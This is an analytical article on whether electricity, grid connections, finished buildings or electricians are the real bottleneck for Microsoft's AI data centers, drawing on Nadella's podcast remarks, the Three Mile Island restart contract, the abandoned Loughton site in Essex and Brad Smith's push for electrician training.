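# Microsoft and Satya Nadella on power versus chips as the AI bottleneck

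## Nadella's statement that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in

On 31 October 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the technology podcast BG2 that the company's biggest problem was now finding powered buildings for its AI chips, rather than getting the chips. Microsoft rents out computing through its cloud service, Azure, and runs its own AI products under the name Copilot. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of its largest customers. In the preceding years, most talk of a limit on AI had been about GPUs, the processors on which companies train and run most AI models, and about Nvidia, the dominant designer of them.

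Nadella made the remark in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, where he appeared with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The host, the investor Brad Gerstner, noted that Microsoft and Google had both just told investors their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. He asked whether his guests agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had told him there was virtually no chance of a glut of computing in the next two to three years. In the transcript, Nadella first declines to predict cycles of supply and demand, then says the biggest issue is power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Otherwise, he says, a company may end up with chips in storage that it has nowhere to install, and he adds that "that is my problem today". He says chip supply is not the issue: "I don't have warm shells to plug into."

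A warm shell is a data center building with power and cooling already in place, ready for servers. The term comes from commercial property, where a cold shell is the bare structure. Altman thought a glut would come "for sure", but he could not tell whether it would take two or three years or five or six.

### Two supply chains

An AI data center needs the output of two long supply chains at the same time. In one, a chipmaker etches processors onto silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that only a few suppliers make), and manufacturers assemble the packages into servers and racks. In the other, a developer buys or leases land, secures a grid connection (the permission and equipment to draw a stated amount of power), constructs a building, and installs transformers, cabling and cooling. Neither chain generates revenue until a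 technician connects a rack in a finished hall.

Chips and buildings are planned on different schedules. Nvidia now releases new chips about once a year, and a large buyer can order them fairly late. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said on the earnings call of 29 October 2025 that the company does not add processors and storage equipment until customers' contracts start (Microsoft, 2025). She expected buildings to be used for 15 to 20 years, and a developer has to start them well before knowing exactly who will use them.

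Deals made by Nscale, a British company that supplies Microsoft with AI computing, give some idea of the delays. In September 2025 Nscale (2025) announced a site at Loughton, in England, with GPUs due to arrive about a year and a half later, in the first quarter of 2027. In October Nscale (2025) promised Microsoft computing in Texas from the third quarter of 2026, less than a year away, but on a site it was leasing from another firm. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a second building in Portugal and more chips there, due from late 2027. The true lead times are longer than these intervals, since a developer has usually found the land and opened talks over the grid connection before announcing anything. The last step can be quick. Nadella said in November 2025 that Microsoft was running a real workload at its new Atlanta data center about 90 days after taking over the space.

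### How a shortage of power leaves chips idle

Economists call the input whose shortage limits output the binding constraint: more of any other input would not help. For an AI data center with only two inputs, the relation is

chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (powered capacity ÷ power per chip)

where "powered capacity" means megawatts available in finished buildings, not megawatts on order, and "power per chip" includes each chip's share of everything around it, such as the server, the network and, depending on how one counts, the cooling.

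The Loughton plan implies about 2.17 kW per chip, based on Nscale's figures of 50 MW for the site and 23,040 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at the start. Nscale called the 50 MW "AI capacity" and did not specify whether that includes cooling. If cooling came on top and added a fifth, the real draw would be about 2.6 kW per chip. In Texas, Nscale planned about 104,000 chips of the same type on a campus of about 240 MW, or 2.3 kW each. That is close enough to make 2.2 kW a reasonable working figure, though it is more likely to be too low than too high.

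Suppose a company has 100,000 such chips and 150 MW of powered capacity. At 2.2 kW each, 150 MW runs about 68,000 chips, and the remaining 32,000 sit idle. Buying another 10,000 chips would add 10,000 idle chips and no output. Another 10 MW would run about 4,500 of the idle chips, and running all 32,000 would take 70 MW. With the Texas figure, the number of idle chips rises to 35,000, and with the extra fifth for cooling it passes 40,000. If the company had only 50,000 chips, 40 MW of its 150 would go unused, and chips would be the constraint.

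A real fleet is more complicated because power and chips have to match at each location. A company can ship GPUs across an ocean but not a substation, and customers or regulators may require a particular location. Nadella gave the example of European rules that stop Microsoft from sending a request to Texas and back. So a company can be short of power in one region and have spare power in another, even when its totals seem to balance.

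The idle chips in the example exist because the company bought too many for its buildings. A buyer who foresees the shortage of buildings will order fewer chips, and power can then be the binding constraint even with no idle chips. The number of idle chips depends on how far the buyer misjudged the timing, so the size of Microsoft's surplus is weak evidence of how severe the power shortage is.

### Reading the words closely

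Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, where they were, or how long they had been in storage. In the sentence about inventory, he first described what "may" happen to a company that cannot build fast enough, then called "that" his problem today. "That" most naturally refers to the pile of chips, and some GPUs probably were waiting. But it could also refer to the slow building, because he next explained the problem as a lack of warm shells. Other remarks by Nadella and Hood that week suggest that Microsoft was trying not to hold much stock. Hood had described buying equipment close to the start of contracts, and Nadella, later in the same podcast, described the danger of ordering too many chips of one type.

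Much of the coverage dropped Nadella's conditional wording. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* kept it in the headline, but in the text Nadella says outright that Microsoft has the chips. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs*, from December 2025, made the strongest claim in its title, although Andy Patrizio conceded in the article that Nadella had not said how many data centers were affected, and that a single one would not be too bad. Patrizio guessed that they were sites in Wisconsin and Ohio where Microsoft had paused construction, but Nadella had not mentioned either.

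Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* influenced many later accounts, but it claims more than Nadella did. He named two things, power and the speed of building near it, and emphasized the building when he summed up the problem as a lack of warm shells. A company can lack warm shells because no power plant has electricity to spare, but also because the utility has not yet built the line, a transformer is late, or contractors have not finished the cooling. These problems call for different remedies, and only the first is a shortage of electricity in the ordinary sense. The phrase "close to power" even suggests that power was available in some places and that construction there was the slow part. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* came closer by explaining the shells as empty buildings with power and water already connected, but its headline also referred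 to a "power shortage".

Some minutes later in the podcast, Nadella said of Microsoft that "we're not demand-constrained, we're supply-constrained". He was talking about the supply of computing to customers, which was short whatever the cause, so he was not retracting his earlier statement that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. When Gerstner suggested that Azure, which had just grown 39% in a year, could have grown 41% or 42% with more computing capacity, Nadella agreed without hesitation.

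### The same complaint in December 2024

Nadella had made the point on the same podcast almost eleven months earlier. In mid-December 2024, Gerstner asked whether Microsoft still faced limits on supply. Investing.com's *Nvidia stock continues slide on chip supply comments* (2024) quoted Nadella as answering, "I am power, yes. I am not chip supply constrained", and then saying that Microsoft had definitely been constrained in 2024. The Motley Fool's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella just said something that could be terrible news* (2025) added a word in brackets, "I am power [constrained], yes", which is surely what he meant. The version in Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024) omits power and mentions only the easing of chip supply.

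Investors, too, paid more attention to the half about chips. Investing.com linked the remark to a fall in Nvidia's share price, and The Motley Fool's writer wondered whether demand for AI was slowing, chip supply was improving, or both. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as the next largest customer. A company that has just received that many chips may well run short of space for them.

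Some outlets later combined the two interviews. Notebookcheck quoted Nadella as saying "not chip supply constrained" on the podcast with Altman, but he had said those words in December 2024. Gizmochina made the same error in paraphrase, presenting the end of the chip shortage as a surprising update. What Nadella said in October 2025 was "It's not a supply issue of chips", which means much the same. But combining the quotations suggests a sudden change in the autumn of 2025, when Nadella had been reporting the same condition for most of a year.

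He had also been too hopeful, expecting in December 2024 that Microsoft would be "in better shape going into 2026", according to the longer quotation that The Motley Fool printed. On the call of 29 October 2025, the day before Nadella recorded the second podcast, an analyst asked whether the industry was in a bubble. Hood replied that for the past few years Microsoft had not really been short of processors but "short the space or the power" to put them in. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood said. Demand was rising in too many places at once, and Hood now expected Microsoft to stay "capacity constrained", meaning it had more customer demand than computing capacity, until at least the end of its fiscal year in June 2026.

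Hood's version is the more careful of the two. She cited "space or power" rather than power alone, and she was describing the past few years, so she left open what would be scarce next. On the same call, she announced higher spending on GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors). A company that had nowhere to put its chips would have reason to spend more on them only if it expected buildings to open soon. Microsoft did expect that, and Nadella told the same analysts that its total AI capacity would grow by more than 80% within the year. Microsoft had invested $34.9 billion in the quarter. Roughly half went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and $11.1 billion went on leases, mostly for large data center sites.

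### Why Microsoft did not want too many chips of one generation

On the podcast, Nadella argued against buying chips before the buildings for them are ready. Nvidia's GB300 was arriving while companies were still installing its predecessor, the GB200, and he said nobody wants to have ordered a mass of GB200s "only to find the GB300s are in full production". On the earnings call he said that Microsoft buys some of Nvidia's hardware each year to keep a mix of ages in its fleet, and does not buy one version and "load up for all the gigawatts we have". According to Wallstreetcn's account of the 2024 interview, Nadella credited this approach to Huang, who advised that with equipment lasting about six years, Microsoft should buy a portion annually, train models on the newest chips, and move the older ones to serving users.

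Idle chips go out of date as newer ones are released, even though they don't wear out. Suppose a chip has a useful life of six years from the day it leaves the factory. Half a year in storage then uses up a twelfth of its value. For the 32,000 idle chips in the example above, that is equivalent to losing about 2,700 chips, in addition to leaving customers unserved. With a useful life of four years, the loss is equivalent to 4,000 chips. Most of this loss may not appear in the accounts at first, because companies normally start to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use.

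Scarce power makes the loss worse. When power is the limit, a data center's output depends on how much work its chips do per watt, and a new generation usually does more. If next year's chips do 50% more work for the same power, a company without a stockpile can fill its new building with them. A company with a stockpile must either install the old chips when its delayed building opens and get two thirds of the output it could have had, or buy new chips and leave the old ones unused.

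All of this favors putting up buildings early and buying chips late. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, put the equipment at 75% of the total cost of a data center. At that share, an empty building costs much less than the idle GPUs that would fill it, so a cautious company might be expected to build too many warm shells. Nadella answered that shells also go out of date. By the time of Vera Rubin Ultra, a later Nvidia generation, each rack's power and cooling needs will be so different that a hall designed for today's chips may not suit. Nscale's plan for 66,000 Rubin chips in a 200 MW building in Portugal gives a hint of the change, at about 3 kW per chip if the building holds nothing else. Nadella did not want gigawatts of space suited to only one family of chips, or to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation".

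Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the other interviewer, was not fully persuaded. In the second half of 2024 Microsoft had let go of sites it was about to lease, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had picked some of them up. Patel's firm had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 gigawatts in 2028 and had since cut that to about nine and a half. Patel asked why Microsoft would not build the extra three and a half gigawatts, enough for about 1.6 million GPUs at 2.2 kW each, and use them for Azure or Copilot if OpenAI was too risky a tenant. Nadella replied that Microsoft wanted capacity in other countries, for a wider mix of customers, and spread over more years, and that Nvidia's faster pace had been a big factor in the decision. This is a sensible reason not to overbuild for 2028, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint about two weeks earlier that he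 had no warm shells. Some of the abandoned sites would have opened too late to help in 2025, and a forecast for 2028 cannot show how many would have been ready. Still, the shortage resulted at least partly from Microsoft's decision to take less power, made at about the time Nadella was first saying he was short of it.

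## The Three Mile Island restart and the cancelled Loughton site

"Power" can mean electricity generated somewhere on a grid or a connection that delivers electricity to a particular building. A data center needs both, and a company gets them from different suppliers on different terms. Nadella's complaint about warm shells was more about connections and buildings than power plants. Yet Microsoft's best-known electricity deal is for generation, and it is bringing back a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Loughton site in Essex lacked a connection, and Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had given up on the site.

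### What Microsoft bought in Pennsylvania

On 20 September 2024 Constellation, which owns the largest nuclear fleet in the United States, announced that it would restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island and sell power from it to Microsoft for 20 years (Constellation, 2024). The partial meltdown in 1979 happened next door in Unit 2, which another company owns and is dismantling. Unit 1 stayed shut until 1985, then ran until Constellation closed it in 2019 for economic reasons. Constellation has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center, after Chris Crane, who was chief executive of Constellation's former parent company. The company expected the reactor to add about 835 MW to the grid from 2028.

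The contract is a power purchase agreement, a long-term commitment to buy a plant's electricity. Crane will feed the grid run by PJM, the operator for all or part of 13 states, rather than supply a Microsoft building directly. Microsoft's data centers in the region will keep drawing from that grid through their own connections. According to Constellation, Microsoft aims to help match the power its PJM data centers use with carbon-free energy. Matching is an accounting method in which Microsoft adds up what its data centers consumed over a period, such as a year, and buys some or all of that amount from carbon-free plants on the same grid. When the reactor stops to refuel, the data centers run on other power from PJM's grid.

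Bobby Hollis, Microsoft's vice president for energy, presented the deal as a step toward the company's commitment to become carbon negative. He also mentioned the grid's "capacity and reliability needs", but not AI. In *Microsoft Signs 20-Year PPA with Constellation* (2024), Orrick, the law firm that advised Microsoft, mentioned Crane alongside the 34 GW of renewable energy that Microsoft had under contract in 24 countries. Crane adds about 2.5% to that capacity, but its share of the electricity produced will be larger because a reactor runs nearly all the time and wind and solar farms do not. In its last year of operation, Unit 1 ran at full output 96.3% of the time. At that rate, 835 MW would produce about 7 terawatt-hours a year.

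At the 2.2 kW per chip used earlier, 835 MW would run about 380,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or about 320,000 if cooling needs additional power. These figures are notional because the contract does not include a grid connection for any of these chips. Microsoft's PJM data centers were already using electricity before the deal, and if the company opened no new ones there, the restart would lower its reported emissions without powering any more GPUs. A new Microsoft data center in PJM could also open before the reactor does, if the local utility agreed to connect it. The restart helps power chips only indirectly, by adding supply to a grid that cannot keep taking on large customers indefinitely without new plants.

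### The reactor needs a connection too

Constellation's list of repairs in 2024 included the turbine, the generator, the main transformer, and the cooling and control systems. A closed plant does not keep its place on the grid indefinitely, so Constellation also had to file a new connection request with PJM, which it announced in February 2025. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had already written to PJM to ask for quick treatment. PJM agreed, and Constellation moved the restart forward from 2028 to 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*. Constellation credited PJM's approval with making the earlier date possible. By September, according to Constellation's *One Year Later* (2025), the plant had 500 full-time employees, nearly 80% of the number it needed, and most of the main inspections were finished or close to it.

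PJM would let Crane reconnect in 2027, but it had also found that the transmission upgrades needed to carry the plant's full output safely might not be complete until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). To work around this delay, Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 31 March 2026 for permission to move 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights to Crane from Eddystone, a plant near Philadelphia. These rights let a plant count a stated amount of its output as deliverable when the grid is under strain, and so take part in the market where PJM secures capacity for times of high demand. Eddystone's two 380 MW units were due to close in 2025, but the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has kept them open through a series of emergency orders.

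FERC agreed on 1 June. The transferred rights equal about 91% of Crane's output, so they could cover most of the gap. But FERC wrote only that the transfer could "potentially" increase what Crane can deliver in the interim and make it fully operational before the end of 2030, which is up to three years after the planned restart. Constellation could therefore meet its 2027 target before PJM can rely on the reactor's full output.

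The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had not finished its work either. On 8 June it published a draft finding that the restart would have no significant environmental effect, and took comments until 8 July. Constellation also needs the NRC to grant an exemption and three license amendments, which would let the plant run until its old license expires in 2034. A 20-year contract starting in 2027 lasts until 2047, so its last 13 years depend on a license extension that Constellation has said it will seek.

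Financing has been less of an obstacle. In 2025, World Nuclear News put Constellation's investment at $1.6 billion, or about $1.9 million per megawatt. The US Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan for the restart in November 2025.

### Does the deal add supply where it is needed?

Orrick's description of Crane's output as "net-new" is fair, because the reactor was shut and might well have stayed shut without a buyer. The common objection that matching may only relabel electricity therefore has little force against Crane. It applies to contracts with reactors that are already running, which make Microsoft's accounts look cleaner and other customers' supply look dirtier without adding any power to the grid.

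The objection about location is harder to answer. PJM's territory reaches from New Jersey to Illinois, and a company can match its electricity use with generation anywhere in it, whether or not the lines between the plant and the data centers have spare capacity. PJM's study shows that this is a problem, at least for Crane. A new data center in northern Virginia needs a substation there, and the restart does not get one built sooner.

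The Eddystone transfer also complicates the "net-new" description. Counting only capacity that PJM can rely on, Crane adds at most 835 MW while Eddystone loses 760 MW, a net gain of at most 75 MW. Constellation replies that the Eddystone units can still run, obey the emergency orders and sell electricity without taking part in the capacity market. They had also been due to close anyway, so without Crane the grid might have lost their capacity and gained nothing. This defense is reasonable, but for the next few years the reactor will still partly replace an old plant rather than serve new demand.

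Data centers raise demand for electricity and transmission lines, and a contract with one plant does not stop those costs from reaching other customers' bills. Constellation has mostly responded by pointing to wider economic benefits, citing 3,400 jobs and more than $3 billion in taxes. Those figures, which do not measure the effect on bills, come from a study that Pennsylvania's building trades council commissioned, and its members stand to get some of the work. FERC found that transferring the Eddystone rights would not harm third parties, but that finding covers only the transfer. Microsoft has since pledged to pay enough for electricity that its data centers do not push up residents' bills. Given that the data centers exist, other customers are probably better off with the reactor than without it, since more supply tends to lower prices. It is much less clear whether they are better off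 than they would be with neither the data centers nor the reactor.

### Loughton loses its date

The Loughton site was much smaller, initially 50 MW, though Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) notes that it could later grow to 90 MW. Nscale had pledged £2 billion to build it. Microsoft had set aside part of a $30 billion investment in Britain for the supercomputer inside, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). The grid supply was due by the end of 2026.

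By March 2026, the Loughton site's opening had already slipped to early 2027. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands* attributed the change to Nscale's wish to secure Nvidia's latest chips. It also reported that Loughton Town Council wanted proof that the site would not raise residents' costs, a concern similar to the one in Pennsylvania.

The grid delay became public in July. Pratty (2026), in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reported that Nscale had heard its power would not be ready for the 2027 opening, and that the site was still awaiting a 90 MW connection. The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* said Nscale had won that connection. Both can be true, since a developer can hold a connection agreement years before the network can supply the power. By early October the delay had grown.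 UK Power Networks, which runs the local lines, had told Nscale that it could not provide enough electricity until the early 2030s, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechRadar's. It is unclear whether the site could have had a smaller supply sooner.

On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had recently ended its agreement for the site. Reuters relayed the report and got no comment from Microsoft, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). Nscale told Reuters that it remained committed to Loughton and was exploring other sources of power. It added that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue" did not affect its other contracts. Microsoft confirmed its exit the next day. It told AFP that the decision "relates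 to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

Nscale's phrase "London-wide" matters because 1.7 GW of the UK's 2.4 GW of data centers lie within 20 miles of London, while the country's clean power stations are mostly elsewhere, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. Microsoft could contract with a Scottish wind farm for ten times the power Loughton needs and show the site as fully matched in its accounts, but the site would still have no electricity.

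The queue for connections makes it harder to tell how much of the shortage is physical. Ingham reports that contracted offers to supply new demand in Britain rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Data centers made up at least 80 GW of the June total. Britain's peak demand is around 45 GW, so developers will never build much of this. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for large data centers that accept an offer. Developers would get the fee back once the site has power, but lose it if they left the queue early. For 90 MW the fee would be £21 million to £64 million, or roughly 1% to 3% of what Nscale planned to spend. That might deter a speculator without a customer or money, but Nscale had both. If the lines around London are full, a shorter queue will help only to the extent that speculative projects had reserved capacity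 on them.

### Why Microsoft left

The delay probably explains the cancellation. A customer that wanted 23,000 GB300s in early 2027 has little reason to wait for them until the 2030s, when they will be several generations old. But Microsoft has not publicly given the delay as its reason, and the Telegraph did not specify a reason.

Microsoft's review of on-site power generation may also help explain why it left Loughton. Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* reports that over the summer Microsoft also walked away from talks about Nscale's campus in West Virginia, while it was reviewing its data center portfolio and its share of on-site generation. Nscale's fallback at Loughton was on-site generation. Pratty reported that Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company that makes fuel cells, which usually turn natural gas into electricity without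 burning it. Microsoft may therefore have had to choose between waiting for the grid and accepting a kind of supply it was already reconsidering elsewhere. In that case the grid delay was still the cause, but a customer with different preferences might have stayed.

Loughton also had no finished data hall with GPUs waiting to be installed. In March 2026 Nscale was still hoping to convert an old scaffolding warehouse there, and Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) mentions earlier planning delays. Even if the electricity had arrived on time, Nscale would have had to work fast to have a building ready. The case therefore differs from the one Nadella described, in which there are chips but no shells to put them in. At Loughton the late grid connection removed the reason to build the shell, and Microsoft could spend its money elsewhere before any chips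 were stranded.

Microsoft had plenty of other places to put the computing planned for Loughton. Its agreements with Nscale are worth $44 billion and run until 2033, and Loughton was a small part of them. Six months before its exit became public, Microsoft had agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips from Nscale at Narvik in northern Norway, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). That order is larger than Loughton's first phase. Microsoft therefore lost fairly little computing by leaving, although Britain lost what was meant to be its largest AI supercomputer, or at least the customer for it. A shortage of grid connections around one city mainly affects where a company of this size puts its chips, and starts to limit how many it can run only when the alternatives fill up too.

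### What a contract can fix

Constellation had closed Unit 1 because the economics were poor, and Microsoft's agreement to buy its power for 20 years gave the company a reason to spend money on restarting it. Other projects may be in a similar position. Thomas (2026), in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*, counts over 55 GW of generation that has cleared PJM's connection process but still needs transmission and contracts with data centers. Glen Thomas heads a trade group of power producers, who would profit from such contracts, so the claim that they are ready to build warrants some caution. Microsoft can sign contracts with these producers, but doing so would not provide the transmission.

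To get a grid connection, a company depends on the network operator, regulators and whoever is ahead of it in the queue. Money helps in some cases. Constellation solved part of its problem by transferring connection rights from a plant it was ready to retire, but few data center developers own a plant they could use this way. Generating power on site avoids the need to deliver it over the grid, but can make the data center dependent on the gas network instead. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* counts about 117 active cases and enquiries to the gas network from British data center developers. Britain's grid operator, NESO, has suggested to Parliament that choosing locations for large loads strategically would reduce the need for new lines, which is sensible advice for future sites but comes too late for Loughton.

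The restart will take about three years from contract to first power if Constellation meets its date. That is quick for nuclear power, and possible only because the reactor was already built. The related transmission work may take six years or more from the signing of the contract. At Loughton, Nscale expected grid power about 15 months after it announced the deal with Microsoft, and the wait is now at least four years. Grid work is the slowest part at both sites, even in Pennsylvania, where the plant had a committed buyer, a governor lobbying for it and a restart date that had moved a year closer.

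## Brad Smith on electricians, the grid and who pays

In autumn 2024, the people building Microsoft's AI data centers told Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chair, that a shortage of electricians was their biggest obstacle to expanding in the United States. Smith, who usually represents Microsoft before governments, had asked them about obstacles while preparing for a White House meeting on the country's electricity needs. He had expected to hear about slow permits, delays in getting power or supply chain problems.

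In March 2025, Smith wrote in Fox Business' *The country needs more electricity — and more electricians* that Microsoft had hired many thousands of electricians across eight states, and that some were commuting as far as 75 miles or moving temporarily from other parts of the country. He put the number of working electricians at 780,000, with 80,000 jobs unfilled, and guessed that the country would have to train half a million more within a decade. About 200,000 of them would replace retirees, and the other 300,000 would meet growing demand for electricity from factories, electric vehicles, AI and other sources.

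His proposals were mostly about training. He wanted high schools to revive shop classes, the federal government to open existing education funds and tax incentives to apprenticeships and community colleges, and businesses and unions to jointly forecast the need for workers. The article mentioned the Crane deal but offered no plan for the grid.

In his written Senate testimony in May 2025, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith said that the economy relied on 50-year-old infrastructure that could not meet rising demand. He asked for more transmission and generation, fixed timelines for federal permits, and a lead agency to steer each application. At the hearing, according to S&P Global, he called the federal wetlands permit the number one permitting problem for new electricity infrastructure, because it could take up to two years while state and local permits took less than one. He also repeated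 his claim about the labor shortage more cautiously, calling it "perhaps" the biggest challenge and including pipefitters in it.

### What electricians do once power reaches the site

A large data center usually receives high-voltage electricity from a substation. Electricians install transformers that step the voltage down and panels that divide the supply among the server halls and the cooling equipment. They also connect batteries, which take over almost instantly if the grid fails, and generators, which can carry the load for longer. Pipefitters install the cooling. The company has a warm shell only after crews have tested the whole system, including how it behaves when a part fails.

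If electricians have finished only enough halls to use 100 MW of a 150 MW grid supply, the company can run about 45,000 GPUs at 2.2 kW each instead of 68,000.

Smith's story therefore fits Nadella's complaint about warm shells, since a shortage of electricians can leave too few of them. But Nadella put power first, and Smith's builders did not. They were probably describing different parts of the problem. Smith had asked only about the United States, while Nadella was talking about a worldwide fleet. Construction managers also spend most of their time on sites where the company has already arranged a power supply, so labor would stand out to them. Smith's audience may have mattered too, because he was writing for an administration that controls training funds. The year between Smith's meeting and Nadella's best-known remark does not explain the difference, because Nadella was already blaming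 power in December 2024.

### How short is the supply?

Official projections support Smith's view that the country needs many new electricians, but not his estimate of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* counts 818,700 jobs in 2024 and projects 77,400 more by 2034, about a quarter of the increase Smith expected. That projection may be too low, since the bureau discusses solar and wind power as sources of demand but not data centers. The bureau also expects about 81,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Over a decade that is about 810,000, well above Smith's half million, so recruiting on the scale he described would not be unusual for the trade. Smith's "80,000 jobs open" was probably an earlier version of this annual projection, not a count of vacant jobs.

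The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, modeled AI's extra demand for skilled workers in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*. If the AI boom fades early, CSIS expects AI to require about 63,000 more skilled workers by 2030 than baseline growth would supply, and about 140,000 more if the boom continues. These totals cover ten trades, including electricians.

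CSIS also estimates that each megawatt of AI data center capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work, and that AI will need about 50 GW by 2030. Building all 50 GW from scratch would take 90 million hours, or 45,000 years of full-time work. Spread over five years, this would occupy about 9,000 electricians at a time, or 1.1% of the national total. Even if each megawatt took three times as many hours, the share would be a little over 3%. Power plants would need additional electricians, but the country appears to have enough to build the data centers, if they are willing to move and other builders can spare them.

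Developers want many electricians in the same few places at once. By the same estimate, a 500 MW campus finished within a year would need about 450 electricians throughout that year, and many campuses are going up near small cities. In Abilene, Texas, where a large campus is under construction for OpenAI, a local electrician told CNBC that he knew of a firm that had lost 42 workers in one day. He said the data centers paid at least three times what he could, according to 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026). His account of the other firm's losses is secondhand, but broader figures also suggest a shortage of construction workers. Seattle DJC's *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* (2026) reports a contractors' survey that found data centers were causing a hiring crunch while the rest of the construction market cooled. The share of US construction jobs standing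 vacant rose from 2.4% to 3.4% in the year to the end of September 2026, according to official data cited in 东方财富网's *掀起技工争夺战！得州数据中心以数倍薪酬“虹吸”电工等建筑工人* (2026).

Microsoft is well placed to outbid others for electricians. Fore (2026) reports in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* that union electricians near Washington, D.C., earn about $59.50 an hour once qualified. At that rate, 1,800 hours of work per megawatt cost about $107,000, before benefits and the contractor's margin. Tripling the wage would add about $214,000 per megawatt, which is less than 1% of what Nscale planned to spend per megawatt at Loughton. A company with expensive GPUs on order would pay that to avoid a delay. Homebuilders can't afford to, so much of the shortage falls on them.

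Evidence that a lack of workers has delayed a large AI project is weaker. Fore cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labor shortages. Oracle disputed the report and said its projects were on schedule. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned US capacity to open in the next two years. But Martucci names equipment shortages and public opposition as well as labor, so the forecast doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to a lack of electricians.

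Higher wages can quickly draw electricians from one site to another, but training new ones takes four or five years. An apprentice who started when Smith's article appeared will qualify in 2029 or 2030, although apprentices do useful work before then. New power plants also need the same workers. CSIS assumes six years of skilled labor per megawatt of generation and five per megawatt of data center, so building plants quickly to relieve the power shortage could make the labor shortage worse.

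On this evidence, a shortage of electricians can delay a particular site for months, and Smith's builders had good reason to complain. Over several years, though, the shortage is less likely than grid connections to limit how much Microsoft can build. Microsoft can pay an electrician to move from another state, but it had no comparable way to bring more power to Loughton.

### Who should pay for the training?

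An employer that asks the government to train more electricians is asking taxpayers to enlarge its pool of workers, which also tends to hold down electricians' wages. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the fiscal year when Smith made the request. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft argued that it would be unfair for such profitable companies to ask the public to bear AI's electricity costs. The same reasoning seems to apply to training.

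The best reply is that a company that trains an electrician for four years may lose that worker to a rival as soon as the training ends, as the Abilene story suggests, so each company has reason to train too few and hire from the others. Electricians also go on to wire hospitals and houses, so the public benefits from their training too. And Smith was asking for access to existing funds, not a new program for Microsoft.

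This reply justifies some public money, but the largest technology companies could share the cost, and some have begun to contribute. Google pledged $15 million to train electrical workers, and Meta partnered with a contractors' association on a $115 million academy. Obando (2026) also reports in *Labor squeeze prompts revised construction workforce strategies* that construction firms are increasing their own spending on training.

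Public money would probably add electricians sooner if it raised instructors' pay than if it funded another campaign to recruit applicants. Smith emphasized shop classes, which would help to interest teenagers in the trade. But applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places, according to a contractors' association that Fore cites. CSIS considers the shortage of instructors arguably the tightest limit on training. Teaching often pays $50,000 to $70,000 a year, while an electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field.

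Workers also take a risk that Microsoft does not, because building a data center takes far more electricians than running one. In the 2008 recession, nearly a quarter of the electricians' union's construction members were out of work. If the boom ends around 2030, the people who answered Smith's call will finish their training just as jobs become scarce.

### The promise to cover grid costs

Microsoft also needs the consent of people living near its sites. On 13 January 2026, Smith announced that the company would "pay our way" so that its data centers would not raise residents' electricity prices. Microsoft would ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the power it uses and the infrastructure built to serve it. It would also pay for the transmission and substation improvements its expansion required, and contract for electricity in advance. According to E&E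 News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*, the pledge also covers new power generation. Microsoft also said it would stop asking towns for property-tax reductions.

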